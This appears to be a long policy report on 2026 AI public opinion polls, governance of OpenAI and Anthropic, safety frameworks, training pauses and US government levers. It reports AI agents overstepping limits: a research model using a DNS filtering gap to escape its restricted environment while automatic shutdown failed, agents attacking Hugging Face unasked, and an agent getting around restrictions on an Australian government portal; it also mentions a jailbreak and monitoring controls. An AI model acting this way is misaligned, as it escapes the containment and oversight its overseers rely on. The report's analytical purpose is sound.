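| AP-NORC, September | AI is developing too fast, about right or too slow | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |
| Quinnipiac, September | Four options for what AI companies should do | 30% stop developing powerful AI until its safety can be evaluated, 47% slow down |
| AI Policy Institute, June | Ban AI more powerful than today's until research proves it safe, or have no regulation | 63% ban, 17% no regulation |
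| AI Policy Institute, June | The same ban, or mandatory safety standards | 21% ban, 66% standards |

More people told Quinnipiac that companies should slow down or stop (77%) than told AP-NORC that AI is moving too fast (64%). The most likely explanation is that Quinnipiac's question mentioned safety, while AP-NORC's asked only about speed and offered an easy middle answer.

The word "stop" also covers very different policies. Quinnipiac's stop would last until someone can evaluate the models' safety, which might take weeks, while the AI Policy Institute's ban would last until research proves them safe, which might never happen. Neither pollster said how long a slowdown would last. Anthropic's 14-day wait, the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants and a delay of several years would all count as slowing down, so Amodei and his harshest critics can both cite the 47% as public support.

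Support for a ban depends mostly on the alternative. Assuming the same voters answered both questions, at least 42% preferred a ban to no regulation but did not prefer it to safety standards. The AI Policy Institute reasonably concludes that these voters were rejecting an unregulated industry more than demanding a ban. It found the same pattern with data centers. Respondents preferred a local ban to data centers with no AI rules by 57% to 21%, but preferred data centers with safeguards to a ban by 47% to 38%. CBS News also summarized its September results as showing support for slowing AI development, not stopping it.

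### What people would give up for safety

The most quoted figure in favor of oversight comes from Quinnipiac, which found that 86% support making AI companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", while 9% oppose it. A year earlier, in October 2025, Demand Progress (2025), a progressive advocacy group, had asked 2,000 adults to choose between more government oversight with slower progress and less oversight with faster progress. A smaller majority, 54%, chose more oversight, while 23% chose faster progress and 23% were unsure.

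Both questions mentioned slower progress, so the gap between them doesn't show that support drops by a third once safety involves a trade-off. Demand Progress also offered an attractive alternative, let people say they were unsure, and asked about "government oversight", which is less popular than "independent safety standards". Opinion may also have changed during the year. Any of these could explain part of the gap.

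Besides, slower AI is hardly a drawback for the 64% who think it is moving too fast. A better test would involve delaying something they want. Half of the people in Navigator's poll picked health and science as one of the two things that made them most hopeful about AI, so a pollster could ask whether they would accept safety rules that delayed new medical treatments by a year. None of these polls included that question. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) came a little closer in August, when it found that 59% wanted strict regulation because of AI's risks and 25% wanted minimal regulation to promote innovation.

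The risk of slowing AI development that politicians mention most is falling behind China. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports a Fox News poll from December 2025 in which 8 in 10 voters preferred a careful approach and 2 in 10 preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. The margin is wide partly because "careful" sounds favorable and voters were not told that China would take the lead. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 69% thought it important to stay ahead of China and 81% thought safety should come before innovation. Many people must want both, and as Claims Journal notes, it is unclear which they would choose. AP-NORC's respondents seemed less concerned about China. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about 8 in 10 rated human control of AI as extremely or very important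 for the government, but slightly fewer than half said so of competing with China.

The AI Policy Institute somewhat overstates the balance of its questions when it says that it usually paired each policy with the strongest objection to it. Its standards option mentioned preventing bioweapons and keeping AI under human control, while its no-regulation option only made users responsible for illegal activity. Few opponents of regulation would consider that their best argument. Still, support for oversight ranged from 59% to 78% across the institute's eight versions of the question, and oversight won a majority even in Demand Progress's version. Support for some kind of required check is about as solid as any finding in polling on AI, though how much people would sacrifice for it is still unknown.

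### Distrust of the companies and of the government

Quinnipiac found that 45% of adults have no trust in the leaders of AI companies and another 29% do not have much. While 24% trust them, only 3% said "a lot". *Few Americans have confidence in tech company leaders* (Ludwig, 2026), published on December 4, reports that Pew Research Center found similarly low confidence in technology leaders to act in the public's best interests.

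People can distrust the leaders and still see good in what the companies do. CBS News (2026) polled 2,064 adults in May, with a margin of error of 2.7 points. It found that 78% thought AI companies were trying to give themselves more power and 71% thought they were trying to make scientific and medical advances. These figures add up to 149%, so at least 49% must have believed both.

In *How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders* (2026), YouGov asked on November 13 about the leaders of major AI companies, using almost exactly the words of the title. The answers can't show what kind of trust is missing, because "in general" combines honesty, competence and concern for others. For example, someone could believe Pachocki's admission that alignment is unsolved and still not want OpenAI to decide what to do about it, but a single rating wouldn't record both views.

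Navigator asked whom people trusted to regulate AI and let them pick three answers from a list.

| Trusted to regulate AI | Share choosing it |
|---|---|
| Independent experts outside government and the AI industry | 48% |
| A new federal agency for AI, similar to the Food and Drug Administration | 33% |
| AI companies | 21% |
| An international organization, such as one run by the United Nations | 21% |
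| None of those listed | 17% |

The 21% for AI companies is close to the 24% who trust AI company leaders in Quinnipiac's poll and the 24% who preferred company-led to government-led safety standards in the AI Policy Institute's poll. Across these differently worded questions, about a fifth to a quarter of Americans seem comfortable with the companies in charge.

The 48% for independent experts is weaker support than it looks, because respondents had three picks each. The comparison also favors independent experts over real institutions, since unnamed experts have no record of unpopular decisions. The question did not specify who would appoint the experts, who would pay them or whether they could order a company to stop, and many people who like the idea would probably disagree about those details.

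People also distrust the government. In early 2026, 63% of voters lacked confidence in its ability to regulate AI properly, according to Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence*. AP-NORC found that 39% of adults trusted neither party to do a good job on AI, with the rest split fairly evenly. Only 31% approved of Trump's handling of it. Yet in a Reuters/Ipsos poll quoted by Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026), most voters wanted new rules and thought the administration and Congress were not taking the risks seriously enough. Respondents to the AI Policy Institute's poll also preferred government-led standards to company-led ones, by 62% to 24%. Low trust in government evidently does not lead people to prefer that companies govern themselves, though this does not settle whether their distrust of the companies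 justifies regulation.

British opinion looks similar. Hale (2026), in *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies*, reported on October 2 that three in five Britons were not fans of the AI giants. YouGov's *How do attitudes towards AI companies compare to other industries?* shows that tobacco and gambling firms were far more unpopular than AI companies. Americans and Britons may not be typical. When Pew surveyed 25 countries in 2025, a median of 34% of adults were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, compared with 50% in the United States and 16% in South Korea.

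### Experts and the public on the same questions

In 2024, Pew put many of the same questions to the American public and to about 1,000 AI experts, so their answers to those questions can be compared directly. Among the public, 51% were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life and 11% were more excited. Among the experts, 15% were more concerned and 47% were more excited. While 64% of the public expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, 39% of the experts did.

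In both groups, a little over half worried more that the government would do too little to regulate AI than too much. So experts who look forward to using AI may still want someone to check it, and enthusiasm about AI in daily life is a poor guide to a person's view of catastrophic risk. Many of Pew's experts make a living from AI, and all of them answered two years before the events of 2026. Asking the same questions again would be very useful.

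Public opinion might also move toward expert opinion, or away from it, if people had more information. The Program for Public Consultation, a research group at the University of Maryland, briefs respondents before asking for their views. In its August 2025 questionnaire (Program for Public Consultation, 2025), respondents read that some experts think highly autonomous AI could become uncontrollable and cause massive harm, and then read how other experts regard those concerns. This gives a better idea than a one-line question of what people would think after some reflection. But people who have read a balanced briefing no longer resemble the voters who haven't, and the researchers have to decide what counts as balanced.

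### Whether the companies' warnings made people more afraid

Nathan Gardels, the editor of Noema Magazine, thinks that admitting AI's danger makes the public more anxious. Two days after Amodei called for a slowdown, Gardels wrote in *Conceding AI Danger Raises, Not Reduces, Public Anxiety* (2026) that Amodei had acknowledged that humans are losing control of the latest models. But in the passage Gardels quotes, Amodei warns only that progress could outrun people's ability to control AI if "left unchecked". This gives Gardels's point some support, because even a sympathetic editor thought Amodei had conceded more than he had.

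Philip Ball goes further in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, arguing that the AI industry itself imposed the story that AI could destroy humanity. If either writer is right, public fear should rise after companies issue warnings.

The longest series of polls offers some support. Pew Research Center (2026) has asked the same question about AI in daily life since 2022, and asked a slightly different version in 2021. The share of Americans who were more concerned than excited rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in the summer of 2023. During those months, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a public statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. But ChatGPT also became famous then, which gave people other new reasons to worry. The figure has since stayed between 50% and 52%, through three more years of warnings, up to the latest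 poll in June 2026.

There is less evidence comparing opinion before and after the summer of 2026. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 55% thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 points in a year, according to Bloomberg Law's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). In September, after the rogue agents, the resignation and Amodei's essay, the share was 53%, but opposition to a local data center had risen from 65% to 72% over the same period.

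The share of Americans who think AI is moving too fast does not seem to have grown either. An Economist/YouGov poll in May put it at 71% (Çelebi, 2026). By the beginning of June, YouGov (2026) put it at 65%, almost the same as AP-NORC's 64% in late September. A mid-September poll found that only half of voters thought so (Gold, 2026). Results vary so much between polls a few weeks apart that a modest rise or fall could easily go unnoticed.

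The gap between the parties may have widened. In YouGov's poll, 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans said AI was advancing too quickly. In AP-NORC's later poll, the figures were 76% and 54%. Trump spoke out against slowing down between the two polls, and some Republicans may have followed him. If so, the warnings may have divided people more than they frightened them, but it would take two polls by the same pollster to be sure that the gap widened.

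None of this refutes Gardels. The question about daily life is a poor measure of fear of catastrophe, and people giving AI higher priority would be consistent with the warnings working. Rutgers also found that the share of Americans who are angry about AI rose from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in August 2026, but most of that period was before the July incident, and all of it was before Amodei's essay.

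Better before-and-after data may be coming. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports answers to the same questions from about 1,300 adults in February and March and about 1,300 more in June and July. The later survey ended on July 19, two days before OpenAI admitted that the agents were its own. Repeating the questions would show how much opinion has changed since then, but it couldn't separate the effect of the companies' warnings from the effect of the attack they were warning about.

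An experiment could test whether a company's admission that its methods are inadequate makes people more anxious. A pollster could randomly divide people into three groups and give them all the same facts about the July attack. One group would read nothing more, another would also read the admission, and the third would also read a company's reassurance. If the admission raises anxiety, the group that read it should be more anxious than the other two. With 1,000 people in each group, the margin of error on a difference between two groups would be about 4.4 points, so the experiment could detect a fairly modest effect. It should measure trust separately from anxiety, because an honest warning might well increase both. It should also question people again a few weeks later, since the effect of reading one paragraph may not last.

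The comparison with reassurance matters most because companies cannot keep the public from hearing about danger. Hugging Face, for example, announced the July break-in before OpenAI did. The history of nuclear power suggests that relying on reassurance can hurt an industry. Gruber (2026) quotes an essay by Jim Prosser, who argues that accidents, rather than bad communication, turned Americans against nuclear power. But he adds that the industry had spent two decades talking over the public, so the public did not trust it when the accidents came, and more than a hundred planned American reactors were canceled. Prosser's argument is about one industry, and perhaps the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl would have ruined even a trusted one. Still, it suggests that Gardels is measuring the wrong thing. A warning that makes people more anxious today could leave a company better off after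 an accident, if people remember that the company told them the truth.

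## How AI companies govern themselves

Whether a developer deserves trust depends partly on who inside it can stop a training run or hold back a release. In an ordinary company, the chief executive decides, the board can fire the chief executive, and shareholders can replace the board. OpenAI and Anthropic have each added a body meant to protect the public's interest as well as the investors'.

In the best-known use of such a power, the board of OpenAI, then under a nonprofit, fired Sam Altman on November 17, 2023, because he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The staff revolted, investors pressed for his return, and four days later he was back and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving. An independent review blamed a breakdown in trust rather than worries about safety, as Stokel-Walker (2026) recounts in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, though people often describe the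 episode as safety losing to profit. Either way, a board's right to fire the chief executive has little force if the staff would rather leave with him.

### Who can say no at OpenAI

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation. This is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose and the people its work affects alongside shareholders' profits. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation owns 26% of the business but, under an agreement with California's attorney general, can appoint and remove all its directors.

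Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, decisions about a particular model start with an internal Safety Advisory Group, which recommends safeguards. The company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and Altman, or someone he designates, decides whether the model is safe enough to release. But the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release even if the model meets all of the company's safety thresholds.

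That is more power than most companies give anyone except the chief executive. However, it mainly applies to releases, and the incidents of July and September 2026 both happened during testing and training. The committee can also demand changes to safety procedures, so it could have responded to those incidents, but only after someone told it about them, and in July nobody at OpenAI could have done so for about a week.

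The committee is also only partly independent. Many of the foundation's directors also sit on the commercial board, and Ellen Aprill, an expert on nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". OpenAI has tried to reduce the problem. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits only on the foundation's board, and Paul Christiano, who joined that board in September, attends the commercial one as a non-voting observer. Aprill adds that outsiders can hardly tell how well such a company governs itself, because it does not have to publish much.

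### What Anthropic's listing changed

Anthropic's counterpart to the foundation is its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects four of the company's seven directors. The trust has seats for five trustees, who have no financial stake in Anthropic. One seat is empty, and the other four trustees are the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist, as Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calls the trust "a good governance body, not an AI safety body", which seems fair given who is on it.

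The trustees have no general power to order Anthropic to hold back a model. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the company's stock market filing rules out any trustee authority over daily management or strategy. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, reports that the trust can block important decisions, but Anthropic has not disclosed the terms, so outsiders don't know exactly which ones. Kevin Frazier, who directs a program on AI law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he did not think he had seen any explicit rule leaving the release of a dangerous model to the board. Presumably Dario Amodei and his executives make that decision.

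Anthropic went public on November 19, and the listing mainly changed who picks the other three directors. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by loops (2026), a writer on the forum LessWrong, describes the earlier arrangement. Common shareholders elected two directors, Amodei and his sister Daniela, and holders of preferred stock, the kind that early investors usually buy, elected one. Now the seven co-founders jointly hold a special share that carries 50.1% of the vote on general matters, so they control all three seats. If they cannot form a majority, the share's votes follow those of the public shareholders. The share disappears once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

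Employees may have the deciding say between the trust and the founders. 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026) explains that the trust appoints four directors, but for one of those seats a board committee can refuse an appointment, or a removal that doesn't allege misconduct, and put the matter to an employee vote. The trust is therefore certain of only three seats, the same number as the founders. This is probably what Mowshowitz means when he writes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The division of seats matters only if directors vote as the people who chose them would like, and they may not. But employees are hardly neutral about a long pause, since the listing made hundreds of them worth more than $100 million each, according to Kornbluh.

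All this protects Anthropic from shareholders who want it to move faster. Its status as a public benefit corporation also makes it harder for investors to sue the directors for putting safety ahead of profit. The public gets much less protection, because under Delaware law only shareholders can sue such a company for neglecting its public purpose. Someone harmed by a Claude model could not sue on those grounds.

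Google DeepMind and Meta have no trust or foundation that chooses directors. Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes at Meta, so his opposition to a coordinated slowdown is close to final there. Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold a slim majority at Google's parent company, Alphabet. DeepMind spent years asking Google for a more independent legal structure, but the Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that the talks had ended without one. Google and Meta earn most of their money from advertising, so they could afford a delay in AI more easily than OpenAI or Anthropic could.

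### Safety frameworks and safety cases

All four developers publish a safety framework, a set of rules the company writes for itself on handling severe risks. The company lists dangerous abilities, such as hacking or helping to make biological weapons, and sets the level of each that would call for extra protection. It then tests its models against those thresholds and adds safeguards when a model reaches one. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* dates the first of these frameworks to September 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish one, and four more joined later. By METR's count in 2025, twelve companies had published one.

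OpenAI's framework sets two thresholds for each ability, "High" and "Critical". The company promises not to release a model that reaches "High" until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. For a model that reaches "Critical", it also promises safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. The framework leaves OpenAI much room to judge what is sufficient, even though the company has an interest in releasing the model.

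The frameworks are also easy to loosen. AINews quotes a clause that OpenAI added in 2025, which says the company "may adjust" its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic once promised to pause training if a model's abilities exceeded the company's capacity to control it. It withdrew that promise in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), and defended the change with a version of the race argument. In August, OpenAI said it was rewriting its own framework, just as its Astra model seemed close to the Critical threshold. The new version may well be stricter, and OpenAI described its changes that month as a tightening of standards, but nobody outside the company has to agree to them.

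A safety case is an argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough in a particular setting. Regulators of nuclear power and aviation have relied on such arguments for years. For example, a developer might argue that a training run cannot cause harm outside the company because filters block every route to the internet, monitors would notice an escape, and staff could stop the run in time. A critic can test each of these claims separately, which is much easier than testing a general assurance that the company takes safety seriously.

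In its September 28 guidelines, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because each new level of ability makes a model's behavior harder to predict. This means that the training runs of 2026 went ahead with less than full safety cases.

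### Three pauses

OpenAI and Anthropic have both stopped training after something went wrong, so there is a record to judge them by.

| | OpenAI, announced August 18 | OpenAI, September 20 to October 1 | Anthropic, announced around September 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The Hugging Face attack, and signs that Astra might have reached the Critical threshold | A research model contacted a chatbot outside its closed training environment | Two incidents reported in late July, one of them during a UK government test |
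| What stopped | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release. The largest planned run stayed on hold | Training, evaluation and tool use of the most capable models | Training of unreleased models |
| Length | Two weeks | Eleven days | "Several weeks" |
| What outsiders could go on | METR and Redwood Research's report on the attack, and OpenAI's word about the pause | OpenAI's own incident report | Anthropic's statement, and a promised METR review of the incidents |

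The companies made these decisions themselves. Neither Nolan's account of Anthropic's pause nor TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* mentions an order from a board, foundation or trust. OpenAI told the White House in August that it would delay Astra, but a White House official told Axios that the company had done so voluntarily.

Outsiders could not check even the basic facts. OpenAI did not answer reporters who asked when its two-week pause had begun, according to Shepparton News, an Australian newspaper. Anthropic's dates are vaguer. On August 19, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported Anthropic's position that its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehavior that might require a pause like OpenAI's. About two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused for several weeks because of the July incidents. That pause may well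 have been under way, or barely over, when Anthropic stated its position on guardrails.

#### The September escape

The September incident is the best documented and in some ways the most worrying. An OpenAI research model was working on a question in an environment with restricted internet access. It found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that turns website names into numerical addresses, and used that gap to query an outside chatbot. A monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and it took another two and a half hours for someone to stop the run by hand.

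OpenAI had announced a rule for this situation only a month earlier. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that staff would have 30 minutes to show that an alert was a false alarm, and would otherwise pause the run immediately. In September the monitor worked faster than the company had promised, but stopping the run took about five times as long as the rule allowed. This is the closest the public record comes to a developer trying to stop a model and failing, but TechSpot's account does not suggest that the model resisted, and the run ended once a person intervened.

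OpenAI then stopped much more than it had in August. It abandoned the model that had escaped and planned to train a better-aligned one. It also held back a separate release that had fallen short of its safety threshold. Several scientists welcomed that decision in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*. Andrea Baronchelli, who studies how AI agents behave in groups, found it "peculiar that we even debate this", since nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell a car with brakes that sometimes fail. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford was pleased but did not want such decisions to depend only on a company's voluntary process.

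The rules that followed address the September failure fairly directly. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, describes frontier training without live internet access and a review before a model moves from research to staff use and then to release. The company also built a central system that can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and that cuts off the output if the system goes down (OpenAI's *Control Room*). This is a big improvement on two and a half hours if it works as described. But the 35 seconds start only when someone decides to intervene, and in July OpenAI took about a week to learn there was a problem.

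Some of the new measures take more computing power or staff than companies would need to commit just to look careful. OpenAI's expanded monitoring uses roughly 20% of the computing power needed to run the monitored models, according to SmarterX's *OpenAI pauses frontier AI training*. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security work, starting in April, and cut off most outbound internet traffic from its computing clusters.

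Yet all three pauses came after an incident, and a company that pauses only then is relying on its incidents being small. Roon, a commentator widely believed to be an OpenAI researcher, welcomed the summer's pauses and added, "Next time let's do it proactively". Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that developers needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions.

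### What a pause costs

Anthropic's spending plans make a long pause hard to afford. Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) reports that a filing in early November disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. Third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, and at that rate Anthropic would need about 13 years to take in $895 billion. It is counting on growing quickly, which requires better models. The founders' special share protects them only from shareholders' votes, so Anthropic would still have to pay for the data centers during a pause. However, the commitments fall due over a number of years, and Anthropic could perhaps renegotiate some of them or resell computing capacity, so they do not rule out a pause of a few months.

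Anthropic also told investors that its business depends on recursive self-improvement. Mowshowitz reads the October filing to mean that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it does not achieve this. A month later, Amodei proposed legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. The two positions are compatible if the limits bind every developer, since no rival could then achieve it first. If no such law passes, though, Anthropic has told its shareholders to expect it to keep pursuing recursive self-improvement.

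The warning about models that Anthropic cannot adequately verify comes from the same stock market paperwork. It partly protects the company from shareholders who might later claim that Anthropic misled them. It doesn't protect the people most exposed to a badly understood model, who may never own a share. Still, the listing forced Anthropic to disclose its debts and uncertainties in more detail than a private company has to, and OpenAI has so far postponed doing the same.

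Mowshowitz also concluded from the filing that Anthropic would not pace its development on its own, beyond admitting outside evaluators. The 14-day wait and six-week pretraining delay that Anthropic announced about a month later went a little further.

### The case for self-governance

Developers have a practical advantage over outsiders because they see a model first and can act within hours. In September, OpenAI noticed an escape, published a report on it, stopped its most capable models and resumed work, all in less than two weeks. A legislature might not have scheduled a hearing in that time. The engineers who wrote the filters also knew best how to repair them.

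Amodei argues that one company can make the whole industry safer, because rivals will copy its safety practices to avoid losing recruits and customers to it. He calls this the "Race to the Top" and says the phrase does not mean hurrying to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI.

Safety frameworks are good evidence that AI companies influence one another's standards. One company's voluntary practice in 2023 became a promise by twenty companies within a couple of years. After the summer's incidents, Anthropic and OpenAI also built similar monitors that can interrupt a model at work. But companies copied the loopholes along with the practice. OpenAI allowed itself to lower its requirements if a rival behaved badly, and Anthropic dropped its promise to pause because others might not pause too. If each developer's standards depend on its rivals' standards, this influence can weaken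 them as well as strengthen them.

Amodei also wrote in November that Anthropic had many times given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. At least two cases fit. Anthropic had trained a first version of Claude by the summer of 2022 but held it back, partly because it did not want to start a race, which OpenAI then started by releasing ChatGPT that November. In September 2025, Anthropic stopped serving Chinese-owned companies, which an executive told the Financial Times would cost it revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. The decision about Claude is better evidence for Amodei's claim, because Anthropic gave up a chance to be first and got little obvious benefit. Cutting off Chinese-owned companies was also a sacrifice, but it fit Anthropic's aim of keeping American companies ahead.

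Anthropic does sometimes act on its principles even when doing so is against its interests. Its conduct in 2026 suggests that people read too much into both the making and the withdrawal of formal promises. In February it withdrew its promise to pause, and it still paused that summer. But nobody outside the company could have counted on that pause, because Anthropic was equally free to continue.

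### The case against it

A developer pays the whole cost of a safeguard but only part of the cost of an accident. To take invented numbers, suppose a safeguard costs $1 billion and removes a 1% chance of an accident that would do $500 billion of damage. On average, it prevents $5 billion of damage. But if the company would have to pay for only a tenth of the damage, the safeguard saves it $0.5 billion on average, which is less than the safeguard costs. A company would also worry about its reputation, which narrows the gap between its own losses and the total damage. But a developer that knew every figure exactly would still have a financial reason to skip the safeguard, so its superior knowledge does not answer this objection.

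Developers also decide when to tell people about an accident. In June an OpenAI agent got around restrictions on an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics, and the Australian authorities didn't learn of it until September, TechSpot reports. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent reached individual patients' records. That may be true, but the Australian authorities were best placed to check, and they couldn't start for three months because they hadn't been told.

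Kornbluh thinks the industry's record already shows that AI companies can't be left to govern themselves. Carmakers, banks and drug companies all have to follow safety rules, she writes, while AI developers have written their own and keep promising to police themselves. She also questions their competence, citing a security company whose agents reportedly needed less than half a day to break into Anthropic's internal systems. She is a little too hard on the developers, since she leaves out the training pauses, which cost money and weren't required by law. But she is right that a promise means less when the company that made it can withdraw it.

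In *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay on the dangers of powerful AI, Amodei listed "AI companies themselves" as the next tier of risk after authoritarian governments, and admitted that this was awkward to say as the head of one. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, he pointed out that these companies control huge data centers, understand the models best, and in some cases talk to tens or hundreds of millions of people every day, whom they could try to brainwash. He also called the money "the trap", because a prize worth trillions of dollars a year makes any restraint very difficult.

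Better filters and faster shutdowns can guard against carelessness, but they would not help if a company's own leaders misused a model that did exactly what they asked. Someone outside the leadership would have to stop them, but Anthropic's listing ten months later gave its founders a majority of the general shareholder vote. The main check on the founders is now a trust whose full terms are secret and whose first trustees they helped choose.

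## What governments and armed forces decide

A government can overrule a developer's founders, trustees and shareholders if it has a legal power that applies. The US government has five main ways to influence frontier AI. It buys models, licenses exports, asks to see new models before their release, controls who may buy advanced chips, and can claim special powers in an emergency. How much influence each gives it depends on what the government could compel in 2026 and what a company could refuse.

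| Lever | What the government could compel | What a company could refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Purchasing | An end to its own contracts, and pressure on its contractors to drop a supplier | Terms of use it dislikes, if it can bear to lose the business |
| Export controls | The withdrawal of a model within hours | An informal request. Against a formal order, it could only sue |
| Access before release | Nothing, on paper | Everything, on paper |
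| Control of chips | A license for selling advanced chips to China | Nothing lawful, though smugglers ignore the rules |
| Emergency powers | Unknown, since nobody has tested them on an AI model | Perhaps a great deal, if courts follow a Supreme Court ruling from February |

### Access before release

In early May the White House suggested vetting frontier models before release, much as the Food and Drug Administration vets drugs, but backed away from the idea within 48 hours, according to Bailey's *A New AI Model Just Changed the Cybersecurity Game. Washington Wasn’t Ready* (2026). On June 2, Trump signed a milder executive order. Under it, the National Security Agency tests how good a model is at hacking and decides whether it counts as a "covered frontier model". If it does, the developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners", whom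 the developer and the government choose together. A rejected draft had allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials had pushed for 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

Developers take part voluntarily. The order expressly disclaims any authority to require licenses or permits, as Alston Privacy's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* points out. Trump could hardly have gone further without Congress. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* (2026) argues that courts would immediately have blocked a permit system with no plausible basis in statute.

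The same essay argues that the order is more powerful than most news coverage suggested. The 30-day review comes before a model's release to trusted partners, not before its public release as reporters described, and the order sets no limit on how long those partners may then have the model to themselves. A model could stay with those partners indefinitely, and the leading developers might not mind, since this would keep newcomers out. This is the most ambitious reading of a vague document, and the essay concedes that the order may have no effect. Still, within a day of the signing, one law firm was urging companies to position themselves for trusted-partner status, although the order has no criteria for it.

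OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 because the government asked it to, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026). OpenAI could formally have refused, but it is hard to judge how free it felt to do so because the administration has not published the framework that the order called for. Conner says outsiders do not know basic things about the framework, including which models it covers and whether it stops a developer from sharing a model with a foreign government. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about it, The Information reported (*Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, 2026). There are good reasons to keep the hacking tests secret, since a developer could train a model to do badly on tests it knew about, but those reasons do not apply to a list of who has to do what, and by when.

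The government also has few people who could judge what it sees. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) reports that its civilian testing center, part of the Commerce Department, had about 30 staff in July and had received about $30 million in total since 2024. The center had still completed more than 40 evaluations and signed agreements to test models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before deployment. Kornbluh puts its budget at about $10 million a year and compares that with the $2.1 billion the Food and Drug Administration spends on overseeing drugs. The National Security Agency has much more money, but its task under the order is to measure how well a model can hack. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July were certainly good at hacking, but it was more alarming that nobody had asked them to do it.

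### The June shutdown

On June 12, ten days after Trump signed an order disclaiming licenses, his administration demanded one from Anthropic. A Commerce Department letter told the company to cut off every foreign national, including those on its own staff, from two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fable was Anthropic's new public model. Mythos was a version without strict safeguards on biology and hacking, which Anthropic had given to a small number of trusted organizations, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it switched off both models for everyone.

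The trouble began when Amazon's security researchers reportedly found a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the Treasury secretary about it. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power, but Rasser also describes it as a competitor.

In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, law professor Rozenshtein (2026) explains that the government and Anthropic disagree about almost everything that followed. David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, says the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic says the jailbreak was narrow and turned up only a few minor vulnerabilities. It says the government knew about these before Fable's release, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had them too.

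A tester could check part of this fairly easily by sending GPT-5.5 the same requests. If it gave the same answers, withdrawing only Anthropic's models would have done little to improve security. Rasser could not establish whether anyone had independently validated Amazon's findings, and the letter did not describe the security concern in any detail.

The legal basis was plausible but untested. American export rules cover "technology" as well as physical goods, and showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. The Commerce Department can also send a single company a letter requiring it to get a license, with immediate effect and no public consultation. It had already used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. Rozenshtein says this was the first time the department had enforced export controls on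 access to an AI model.

It is hard to decide what Anthropic was exporting. It could be the model's weights, the billions of numbers that make it up, but a customer who uses Fable over the internet never receives those. It could be dangerous answers, such as instructions for a cyberattack, but then the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters were failing to stop them. Or it could be any use of the model by a foreigner, which would justify the whole order but is the weakest interpretation. In January the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under export controls, which suggests that its members doubted existing law covered it.

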